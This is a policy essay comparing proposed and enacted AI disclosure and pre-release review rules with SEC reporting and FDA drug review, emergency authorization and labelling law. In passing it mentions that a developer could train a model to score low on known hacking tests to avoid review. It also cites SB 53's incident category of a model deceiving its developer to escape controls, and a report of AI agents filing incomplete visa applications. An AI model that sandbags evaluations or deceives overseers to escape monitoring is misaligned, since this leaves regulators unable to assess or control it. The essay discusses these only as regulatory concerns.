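A second proposal, the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), would let a company replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, Form 10-S. The new form would require the same kinds of information as a quarterly report, but for a six-month period (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). Companies could still announce quarterly results voluntarily. Three groups representing investment advisers, financial planners and analysts told the SEC that the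 change would widen gaps in information (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*).

The two proposals affect each other. Suppose a large company with a December year-end sells shares from its shelf on August 8, just before its next report is due. Under quarterly reporting, the latest accounts in its regular reports would describe the company on March 31, 130 days earlier. Under half-yearly reporting with the same 40-day deadline, they would describe it on December 31, 220 days earlier. The supplement could fill the gap. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund complains that the SEC never studied the combined effect of the two changes. Neither proposal was final by late November 2026, according to A&O Shearman.

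AI lawmakers would face a similar choice. If developers updated their base reports less often, each supplement would have to say more.

### Two new models and ten updates

Suppose a developer releases new models in February and August, and ten updates to them during the year. Some updates make the models better at programming, some connect them to new tools, and others fix faults. Of the 120 pages in a full report, 80 describe matters that rarely change, such as the company's safety framework, who can stop a release, and how the company protects model parameters from theft. The other 40 describe the particular model.

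If the law required a full report for every release, the developer would publish 12 reports totaling 1,440 pages. If it allowed a base report, the developer could publish the 80 common pages once, in January, then add 40 pages for each new model and four for each update, for a total of 200 pages.

California's SB 53, like the laws in New York and Illinois, falls between these two systems. It requires a full report for new models and for those the developer has "substantially modified". If the company decides that two of the ten updates are substantial, it publishes four reports, and the other eight updates require none.

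| | Full report for every release | SB 53, if two updates are substantial | Annual base report with supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 12 full reports | 4 full reports | 1 base report, 2 long supplements and 10 short ones |
| Pages | 1,440 | 480 | 200 |
| What the public learns about a small update | Everything, mixed with repeated text | Nothing that the law requires | What changed |
| Main difficulty for a reader | Finding the new parts | Knowing whether an unreported update matters | Putting the documents together |

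The annual system is 1,240 pages shorter than a full report for every release. Of the pages cut, 880 are repeated text and 360 are detail about the ten updates. Losing that detail could matter, because in four pages a developer can say which tests it repeated and how the scores changed, but not much about how it ran them.

Shorter reports can be more useful. SEC chairman Paul Atkins told a reporter in October 2026 that an 80-page risk section was "crazy" and that too much disclosure can hide important facts (*What Trump's sheriff of Wall Street said in his address*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Experts who have read one of a developer's system cards would probably prefer a clear list of changes to another full card.

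A reader who starts in October would have more trouble, because they would need to read the base report, the August supplement and every update since to understand the August model. Investors have the same chore, but many rely on paid analysts. An AI law could solve this with little extra work by requiring the developer to keep one current version of the report online, with each change dated, alongside the separate supplements.

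It could also copy the rule that makes a company responsible for the old reports it refers to. With each supplement, the developer would confirm that the rest of the base report was still accurate. A developer that had cut its security team in May would have to mention this in its June supplement or publish a false statement. SB 53 does not require this confirmation when a developer ships an update that is not substantial.

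The comparison with securities is weakest for new models. A share that a company sells in October usually gives its owner the same rights as one sold in March. The company's condition changes between the two sales, and its regular reports describe those changes. A new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, so an annual report written in January cannot describe them. The supplement for a new model therefore has to contain its own test results and risk assessment, and the base report saves little more than the 80 common pages.

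Lawmakers would also have to decide which developers could use supplements. A developer's reporting record is a better test than its size, because a rich company can still publish late or vague reports. A developer could qualify after a year of complete and timely reports. Until then, it would publish a full report for each new or substantially modified model. The SEC's point about market interest still applies, because thousands of people read the system cards of the best-known companies, but the fourth supplement from a little-known developer might have no outside readers. A regulator might have to read those supplements itself.

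### When should a full report be due again?

A base report needs an expiry date because small changes add up and make the old text misleading. Three years is too long for AI, since a model may stay in use for only 10 to 15 months. A year would be more reasonable, and the EU's Code of Practice already calls for updates every six months for a company's most capable models.

Some changes should also require a new full report before the expiry date. SB 53 leaves it to large developers to define "substantially modified" in their frameworks. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what standard they use.

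Even with published criteria, the word "modified" could leave out important changes. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan describe how models that reason before answering do better on many tasks when they have more computing time to think. A developer could double that time without changing any parameters. The model would then solve harder problems, including harder hacking problems, but the developer could argue that it had not modified the model. Connecting the same model to a web browser or a company's internal software raises a similar question.

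The EU Code compares a new model's risk with that of an earlier one. A company can treat a new model as similarly safe if three things are true:

- The company finds no materially different way in which the new model could cause a large-scale disaster.
- On quick standard tests, the new model scores no higher than the earlier one, apart from a negligible margin.
- The company knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities or safeguards that would raise the risk.

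The company can then skip some of the more expensive steps, including outside evaluation. This comparison is a better test than "substantially modified" because it is based on danger, and a small change to the parameters can be dangerous. It also covers changes in the tools that a model can use. But the company runs the comparison itself, and quick tests may miss a new ability. For example, a model that has become much better at a rare laboratory technique could get the same score as before on general biology questions.

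Whether an update requires a new assessment also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a hacking test, and each of ten updates adds three points. If the rule ignores changes of up to five points and compares each update with the one before, no update requires a new assessment, even though the score reaches 70. If the rule compares each update with the last version that the company fully assessed, the second update exceeds the limit. Courts found the same weakness when federal agencies reviewed projects in small pieces. The EU Code reduces the problem by normally requiring that the earlier model has completed the full assessment.

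Following Form 8-K, a rule could combine such judgements with factual triggers. A developer could owe a new assessment, regardless of the model's test scores, when it published the model's parameters, removed a safeguard, or gave the model a new way to act on other people's computers. If the rule relied on judgement alone, a developer could always decide that a change was unimportant. With these triggers, several of the ten updates might require a new assessment. To keep the rule practical, a developer that added a web browser could reassess only the risks that a browser affects, such as hacking, and leave the biological-weapons assessment as it was.

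### Regulating the company instead of the model

A base report is mostly about the company, so lawmakers could decide who must write one based on the company, not its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in July 2025, before SB 53 passed. Their main example was SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024 that used the computing threshold SB 53 later adopted.

Their first objection is that the computing power used to train a model has become a poor guide to what it can do. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Raising or lowering the threshold does not fix this. As computing gets cheaper, any fixed threshold will also cover more and more ordinary models, which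 would distract regulators who have few technical staff.

They also doubt that regulators can count the operations consistently. Developers train models partly on data generated by other models, so the law must say whether the computing power used to generate that data counts. Training runs often fail and restart, and the law would need a rule for the wasted computing power. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its training may never end. States could answer these questions differently, and a company could design its training to stay just under the limit.

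The most important objection to release-based reports, as far as timing is concerned, is that many dangers come from a company's conduct, which a report on a finished model might not cover. For example, a developer could let a rival steal its research or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dangerous properties may also appear during training, before there is anything to release. A year-round duty on the company would cover the time before a release as well.

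Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building the most advanced systems. Finance and insurance law already regulate at the company level, because firms in those industries keep changing their products.

A spending threshold would miss a company that spent little to alter a powerful open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Regulators would also have to define spending, for instance by deciding whether a discount from a cloud provider counts. But companies already keep accounts that auditors check, so spending is probably easier to verify than the computing power used for one model.

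SB 53 applies tests to both the company and its models. A revenue test decides which companies must publish frameworks and risk summaries, but a company has no duties unless it has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold. A developer with very high revenue whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties, even if one of those models was as capable as a rival's larger model.

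Regular company reports would not remove the need for information about each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules should still apply to models, within a system built around companies. A company's spending could determine whether it files a base report, and changes in a model's abilities could determine when a supplement is due. A separate rule would then have to cover a small company that spends too little to file a base report but has a dangerous model.

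### Using the SEC's own reports

Public companies already file annual and event reports, so Ilan Strauss, Tim O'Reilly and two colleagues suggest using them for AI. Their brief, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), develops the argument for an AI "prospectus" that Strauss and O'Reilly had made elsewhere. They propose four steps:

1. The SEC would explain which AI risks and events count as material.
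2. Annual reports would have a section on a company's AI strategy, risks, management and dependence on other companies' models.
3. Form 8-K would have an item for material AI incidents, such as a long outage or errors that a company has to correct for many customers.
4. The SEC would punish companies that exaggerate what their AI can do.

The SEC did something similar for hacking in 2023. It required companies to describe their defenses every year and report an attack within four business days of deciding it was material. Strauss and colleagues think this worked. Companies now report attacks faster and in a more comparable form, and seem to spend more on security.

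The argument that AI needs the same treatment draws on 7,856 event reports that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all of them concerned business deals or financial results, and hardly any described a risk. In their annual reports, 56 percent of the 500 largest American companies listed AI as a risk, but often in vague standard language. This evidence shows that companies say little about AI risks, but not how many material incidents they failed to report, since they may have had few.

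The plan by Strauss and colleagues would have missed the main developers when it was written, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private. A 2012 law raised the number of shareholders at which a company must start reporting from 500 to 2,000, and stopped counting employees who received shares as pay. An investment fund that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse these changes so that a very large company cannot stay private indefinitely. Anthropic's offering has since brought it into the reporting system, but a developer that never sells shares to the public can still stay outside it.

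The larger limit is the materiality test, which weighs how likely an event is against how much it would matter to investors. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a developer's model will help someone start an epidemic, and that the lawsuits would cost the developer $100 billion. The expected loss to shareholders is $10 million a year, which is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion. The deaths count only through what the company might have to pay. Shareholders also cannot lose more than the value of their shares, however large the disaster.

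The SEC is also moving away from broader disclosure. In Atlanta in October 2026, Atkins said the agency should ask only for financially material information and mocked the climate reporting rules that the SEC adopted in 2024 but never put into effect. "We're not the Securities and Environmental Commission," he said, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Supporters of those rules, including many large investors, had argued that climate risks were financially important. The SEC would probably respond the same way to a rule on AI disasters. Congress could instead use the SEC's filing system and deadlines but replace the investor test with a list of dangers such as the one in SB 53. It would then need to have another agency read the reports, because the SEC has no staff trained to judge a test for biological weapons.

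## How short can a pre-release review be?

A regulator needs longer to check a new model before its launch than the afternoon in which a developer can write a four-page supplement. Current American plans for AI give the government 30 days, or 60 at most. The FDA has sometimes decided on medicines faster, and in 2020 it made one such decision well and another badly.

### Emergency use authorization

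An emergency use authorization (EUA) is temporary permission to use an unapproved medical product in a declared emergency. Congress created the present system in 2004, when it feared attacks with anthrax or smallpox. A federal secretary first determines that there is an emergency or a threat of one, and the health secretary then declares that the emergency or threat justifies using unapproved products. When the health secretary ends the declaration, the authorizations that depend on it end too.

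For a normal approval, a company must provide substantial evidence that its drug works. For an emergency use authorization (EUA), the FDA needs only a reasonable belief, based on all the evidence available, that the product "may be effective". It must also conclude that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved product is available. A drug with little evidence behind it can meet the "may be effective" standard, so whether it is authorized depends heavily on how strictly the FDA weighs benefits against risks.

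In return for the lower standard, doctors and patients get fact sheets explaining that the FDA has not approved the product, what its known benefits and risks are, and how much remains unknown. Patients also learn that they can refuse it and what the alternatives are. The FDA publishes its decision, can require the company to report serious side effects, and can revoke the authorization when the evidence no longer supports it.

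### Two decisions from 2020

The health secretary declared on March 27, 2020 that the coronavirus pandemic justified emergency authorizations for drugs. The next day, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs, for hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. President Trump had already publicly praised the drugs. The evidence consisted of laboratory tests, in which the drugs slowed the virus, and reports on small groups of patients without a reliable comparison. The FDA did not hold a public committee meeting.

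In early June, researchers announced the results of RECOVERY, a large British trial that had randomly assigned about 4,700 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine or to usual care alone. After 28 days, 25.7 percent of the patients assigned to the drug had died, compared with 23.5 percent of those assigned to usual care. The difference could have been chance, but a drug that saved many lives would not have produced those figures. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, 79 days after issuing it.

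Pfizer asked for an emergency use authorization for its vaccine on November 20, 2020 and received it on December 11, three weeks later. Its main trial had started in July and enrolled about 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. Of the 170 who fell ill with COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, so the vaccine was about 95 percent effective.

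The FDA had told companies months earlier what evidence it would want. In June it said that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. In October it added that companies should have followed at least half of the volunteers for at least two months after their last dose, because serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within six weeks. The October rule made an authorization before the November election almost impossible, and the White House reportedly tried to block the rule.

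During the three weeks, FDA staff checked the company's analysis against the data on individual volunteers. They posted their findings two days before a public meeting on December 10, where outside experts voted 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention.

The three weeks were therefore the last step of a much longer process. The FDA could review the data quickly because the trial was finished and everyone knew the standard. It authorized hydroxychloroquine before the important trial had reported, when there was so little evidence that a longer review would not have helped. Hiring more staff does not speed up every part of a review, since it could not have shortened the two-month follow-up.

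Even the vaccine trial was too small to measure the rarest reactions. In the first ten days of general use, American officials counted about 11 severe allergic reactions per million first doses.

### Deadlines for drug reviewers

Outside emergencies, the FDA has several ways to move faster. Priority review takes four months off the agency's goal for reviewing an application, while accelerated approval mostly shortens the trials, because the company can prove the drug's real benefit after approval. That proof can come late or not at all. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the agency's move to withdraw approval, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

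The best-known evidence on review deadlines comes from a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine by Daniel Carpenter (later a co-author of *An FDA for AI?*), Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared the approval dates of drugs with new active ingredients to the target dates that the FDA had accepted under the 1992 user-fee law, and found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious label warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

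Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first figure is very uncertain, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also told the journal that the records contained errors and that, after correcting them, they found no significant link. Carpenter and his colleagues stood by their conclusion, and in 2012 he and another group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Rushing is one possible reason. Another is that a drug with confusing trial results may both take up all the available time and cause more trouble later, whatever the deadline.

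Since June 2025 the FDA has been trying a much faster review. It promises a decision in one to two months for drugs selected to receive a national priority voucher, such as those that would bring manufacturing back to the United States. The company must send its manufacturing details and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so reviewers do some of the reading before the clock starts. Reviewers from several offices then discuss the drug together instead of passing the file along. The FDA can take longer if the data are weak or complicated.

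The first approval under this program, in December 2025, took about two months. But the drug was Augmentin XR, a version of a common antibiotic that the FDA first approved in 2002, so it was an easy test. Nobody can yet tell whether drugs reviewed this way will cause more harm, because the safety problems Carpenter counted often took years to appear.

### Environmental reviews in 14 and 28 days

In April 2025 the Interior Department announced that it would finish environmental assessments for some energy and mining projects in about 14 days, and full environmental impact statements in about 28. The statutory limits are one year and two years. The department relied on the national energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day in office. The faster route covers oil, gas, coal, uranium and several other sources, but not wind or solar.

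The department approved the first project, the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah, in May 2025 after an 11-day review. This was another easy case because the company was reopening an old mine and expected to disturb only about three acres of new ground. Under the emergency procedures, people have about ten days to comment on a full impact statement, and the department need not invite comments on a shorter assessment.

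Fifteen states sued over the emergency declaration, arguing that there was no emergency in a country producing record amounts of oil and gas. Lawmakers would face the same dispute over what counts as an emergency if they created a similar exception for AI. Developers and officials often say that the United States is in a race with China, which has no obvious end. If competition counted as an emergency, every launch could qualify for the faster review.

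### Thirty days of government access

Trump's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary review for models that are unusually good at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access to the model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners.

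Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut from the earlier draft's 90 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. The length of the review was therefore a political decision, and testers may need more or less time.

The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a weekend and still be taking part. The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although news reports, such as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), describe it as ending with the public release. A company could give the government 30 days, then let 100 security firms and hospitals use the model for two months before launching it publicly. Officials would have three months to form a view, though the order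 does not require the company to wait for it.

The government helps choose those partners. The aim is to let the people who defend banks, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses before criminals get the same tool. But the order sets no criteria for choosing the partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute that officials could use such a power against companies in conflict with the administration. He had some reason to worry, because the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Anthropic had sued.

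Companies that stay out of a voluntary program could also find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners themselves, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a memo by lawyers at Skadden. The lawyers advise developers to obtain security clearances for their staff before the tests begin.

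### A framework that nobody outside can read

Federal agencies had 60 days to work out the details and finished in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on August 4 that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published anything.

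*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and right called for the framework to be published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A small company cannot prepare for a review if it has never seen the rules. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to hand over the key documents anyway.

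The government has also become less open about its results. A small Commerce Department center tests AI models. Gold, a CNN reporter, wrote in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it models before launch. The administration then told the center to stop publishing its reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

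Some of this secrecy is sensible, because developers who knew the exact questions in the hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the review. But that reason doesn't apply to the confidentiality terms, the timetable or the way officials pick trusted partners. The FDA keeps individual drug files secret under published rules.

### The American AI Security Act

Congressmen Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026, which would make the review compulsory. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after a substantial modification. They would also have to hand over information about its training, safety tests and launch plans. The NSA would check whether the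 model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a much wider task than the hacking tests in the executive order.

Under the bill, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before launch, much like drug approval. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway, just as a drug trial can start if the regulator doesn't object in time.

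| Review | Time allowed | If the reviewers have not finished |
|---|---|---|
| First human trial of a drug | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Emergency use authorization | No fixed limit | Nobody may use the product under an EUA |
| Drug with a national priority voucher | One to two months, as a goal | The drug stays off the market |
| Emergency environmental review | About 14 or 28 days | The project waits for its permit |
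| June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days, voluntary | The developer may release the model |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer may deploy the model |

The lapse rule protects developers from an agency that delays by doing nothing, and it is reasonable if the NSA has enough people to finish its review on time.

If eight companies each released five new or substantially modified models a year, the NSA would have 40 reviews to do. Three or four would be under way on an average day, or six or seven if every review took the extension. Launches tend to cluster because companies respond to their rivals' releases. If the NSA fell behind, models would reach the public without a finished review, and the most complicated models would be the most likely to do so.

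When the drug deadlines were introduced, companies' fees paid for more reviewers. By contrast, the Commerce Department's testing center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The FDA collects more than $10 million in fees from three drug applications with clinical data. The center has also had no permanent director for months. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, but that argument holds only if the government has the capacity itself.

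Reviewers also need a way to deal with an incomplete file. Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. If the NSA had no such power, a developer could hand over weak test results and wait for the 30 days to pass.

### What can anyone test in 30 days?

Automated tests are quick. A prepared set of hacking challenges can run in a few days, and the NSA's classified tests will already exist when a model arrives. Experts can spend two or three weeks trying to get around a model's safeguards, although the developer may change the safeguards in the meantime and make some of that work out of date.

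Tests that involve people take longer. To find out whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit and train volunteers, then compare those who use the model with those who don't, which can take months. Testers also find some abilities late. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had allowed about six months to test GPT-4 before its 2023 release. According to one tester, some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A 30-day review would have missed them. Testing methods have improved since then, but models have also become more capable.

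AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are especially slow to check. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Someone has to read through the steps, and there is still no standard process for doing that.

If a model stays in use for 10 to 15 months, a longer review of 60 days takes up 13 to 20 percent of that time. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, says model generations come weeks apart. A developer might therefore have the next model ready before the government had finished reviewing the current one, and might use it internally while waiting.

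Much of the work could happen earlier, as it did with the vaccine. Officials could publish the standard a year ahead, and outside testers could follow a model through training, so that the final review only had to confirm what they already knew. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that the AI companies that signed a voluntary pact with Trump in September 2026 agreed to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. Those experts could do much of this preparation. But the Associated Press reports that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or drop their evaluations, which Pfizer could not do with the FDA.

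The trusted-partner stage could provide something like the vaccine's two months of follow-up. If 100 organizations used a model for eight weeks and reported every serious problem, the government would learn about problems that the tests did not cover, but the order does not call for any such reports. The partners would also be careful, vetted users, so their experience would reveal more about accidents than about criminal misuse.

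### What should the public get in return for speed?

The emergency rules for drugs give the public less proof than usual but more explanation. An AI law that allowed a shortened review could ask for the same things:

- The government would publish the conditions for using the fast route, and the date on which it would end.
- Users would see a short notice saying that the review was incomplete and naming what nobody had tested yet, for instance help with biological weapons.
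- The developer would finish the missing tests by a fixed date and publish the results.
- Officials could end the permission if those results were bad or never arrived.

The notice would take almost no effort to produce, and a developer could put it at the top of the system card. It would help a hospital decide whether to wait. The last two items matter most to people who never use the model, because a missing test may concern a danger they face.

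Only releases that can be withdrawn should qualify for the fast route. The FDA revoked its authorization of hydroxychloroquine after 79 days, and doctors could stop prescribing it. A developer could similarly withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it could not withdraw an open-weight release, so open-weight releases should not qualify.

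## How should risks found after release be disclosed?

Even a long review before sale misses some dangers that users later discover. Drug law therefore gives both the company and the FDA ways to change the label after approval. The AI laws require developers to report some incidents to officials, but developers can leave the system card that users read unchanged.

### What turns up after approval

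Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Brennan (2017) reported in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that by early 2017, 32 percent of them had a safety problem serious enough for the agency to act. The 123 actions were 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a label), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. Most of these drugs stayed on sale, so patients depended on the new information reaching their doctors. Fricker, reporting for the cancer news service ecancer, wrote that the first problem emerged a median of 4.2 years after approval.

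Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, searched 26 annual volumes of the reference book that doctors used for drug labels. Of 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, 56 (about 10 percent) gained a boxed warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons. Many of the drugs were still new when the study ended. Allowing for this, Lasser and colleagues estimated that a new drug had a 20 percent chance of either outcome over 25 years. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, and half of all warnings and withdrawals came within seven. The FDA said the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

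The size and length of trials explain much of this. Most of the main trials behind an approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, MDedge reports. But some dangers were visible before approval. Lasser and colleagues cite alosetron, which the FDA approved although trials had already linked it to a serious bowel condition, and which left the market within a year.

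Drugs approved on early evidence tend to need more safety corrections after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs had a later safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. It also counted ordinary new warnings, which Downing's study did not, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

A developer may retire an AI model in less time than it typically takes for a drug's first safety problem to appear. Problems with a popular model can surface much faster, because millions of people may use it in the first week, but they will mostly be accidents and wrong answers. A doctor may suspect a drug when a patient comes to the hospital with liver failure, but a criminal who got help from a model has no reason to tell anyone. Developers can look for misuse in the records of models they run themselves, but they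 have no such records for open-weight models running on other people's computers.

### From an injury to a new label

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires drug companies to tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days of first hearing of it. The duty covers events anywhere in the world, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused them, and reporting one is not an admission of fault. Companies report other reactions every quarter for three years after approval, and then every year.

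A reaction is "unexpected" if the current label does not list it. The rule also covers reactions that are more severe or more specific than the label describes, to keep companies from avoiding urgent reports by listing everything vaguely. If the label mentions only hepatitis, for example, the death of liver tissue still counts as unexpected.

Doctors have no similar duty, and Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10 percent of reactions reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system. The system is better for identifying possible reactions than for measuring how often they occur.

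When evidence points to a new danger, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* lets a drug company add or strengthen a warning on the label as soon as the FDA receives its filing, although the agency can reject the change later. The company can also delete a false claim that the drug works. Weakening a warning normally requires approval first. A mistaken warning may frighten some patients away from a useful drug, but removing one by mistake can expose them to a danger the company already knew about.

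This shortcut has two limits. It does not cover the highlights at the top of the label or most of the guide pharmacists give patients, so the parts people are most likely to read take longer to change. Since 2008 the company has also needed newly acquired information and enough evidence of a causal link, a condition the FDA set out in the Federal Register (2008). Public Citizen's *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings* had objected to the causal requirement. Early reports rarely settle whether a drug caused the harm, so a strict reading would delay warnings, though the rule requires reasonable evidence rather than proof.

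Before 2007, the FDA had little power over a company that did not want a new warning. It could start withdrawing approval, which would hurt patients who benefited from the drug, or publicize the danger itself. Negotiations were often protracted, according to the FDA's *Guidance for Industry on Safety Labeling Changes*. Congress then let the agency order a change. A draft update of the guidance, the FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), describes the timetable:

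1. The FDA sends the company a letter with the new information and proposed wording.
2. The company has 30 days to submit a new label or explain why the drug does not need one.
3. If the two sides disagree, they have up to 30 more days to discuss it, unless the FDA extends the time.
4. The FDA can order the change within the next 15 days.
5. The company has 15 days to comply, or five days to appeal.

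A company that used all the time allowed would therefore have to submit the new label about 90 days after the first letter. Companies usually agree before then. The FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists about 70 orders from July 2008 to March 2026, only five of them since the start of 2019. The small number suggests that the threat of an order ends most disputes, but the list does not show how far the FDA softened its wording to reach agreement.

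The public usually learns of a dispute late because the agency publishes its orders but keeps the first letter confidential when it concerns a single company. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reports that the drug industry's main lobby group wants no announcements until the process is over, arguing that early ones make the outcome look final. But until the process ends, doctors keep prescribing from the old label.

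A drug's label can change fairly quickly once a danger is known. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* examined 13 warnings that the FDA or companies added a median of seven years after approval. In ten cases, the new warning came out in the same year as the first published report or the year after, so the long delay was in discovering the danger.

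### Who has to update the warning?

The Supreme Court ruled on the disclosure of drug risks found after approval in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinician injected the nausea drug Phenergan and it entered an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection, and a Vermont jury found the warning inadequate. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it could not strengthen the label to satisfy a state jury because the FDA had approved the existing one.

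The Court ruled against Wyeth six to three. The company could have strengthened the warning on its own through the shortcut, and at least 20 earlier injections had led to gangrene and amputation. The majority held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times, because it knows more about its drug than an agency overseeing thousands of drugs. A company could avoid that responsibility only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the change.

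In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court explained what that evidence must be. Hundreds of patients said that Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, had caused unusual breaks in their thigh bones. In 2008, Merck had asked the FDA to approve a warning about "stress fractures", and the agency had refused. Merck argued that the FDA did not want the warning, while the patients argued that the FDA had rejected only the misleading wording. The Court held that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this.

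AI developers write their own system cards, so they have even less reason than a drug company to wait for an official before disclosing a risk. *Albrecht* could become relevant if a federal agency begins to review models. A developer might then say that officials asked it to keep a weakness secret. Under a similar test, that excuse would work only if the developer had told the officials everything and they had actually refused to let it warn users.

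### What developers must report

All three state laws and the EU's Code of Practice require incident reports, but they differ on deadlines.

| | Prescription drugs | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
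| Who receives the report | FDA | State emergency office, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | State office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What happens to the public document | The company can change the label at once, and the FDA can order a change | No required change | No required change | The company may have to update its Model Report, which is not public |

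California's 15-day reporting deadline matches the drug rule's, but it applies to far fewer events. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, causing death or injury; one of the catastrophic risks in the law causes harm; a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; or a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater risk.

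Three of the four kinds of critical incident require harm to have happened already, so stolen parameters do not count until someone is hurt. The 15 days also begin only when the developer recognizes the event as a critical incident, whereas a drug company's deadline runs from the first report, even if the cause is unclear. New York's original bill, since replaced, counted from when the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had happened, which left less room for a slow investigation.

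Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026). Nobody died or was injured, so California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report unless the agents had deceived Anthropic. Jay Clayton, who leads the federal task force on AI, cited the incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and prevent a repeat.

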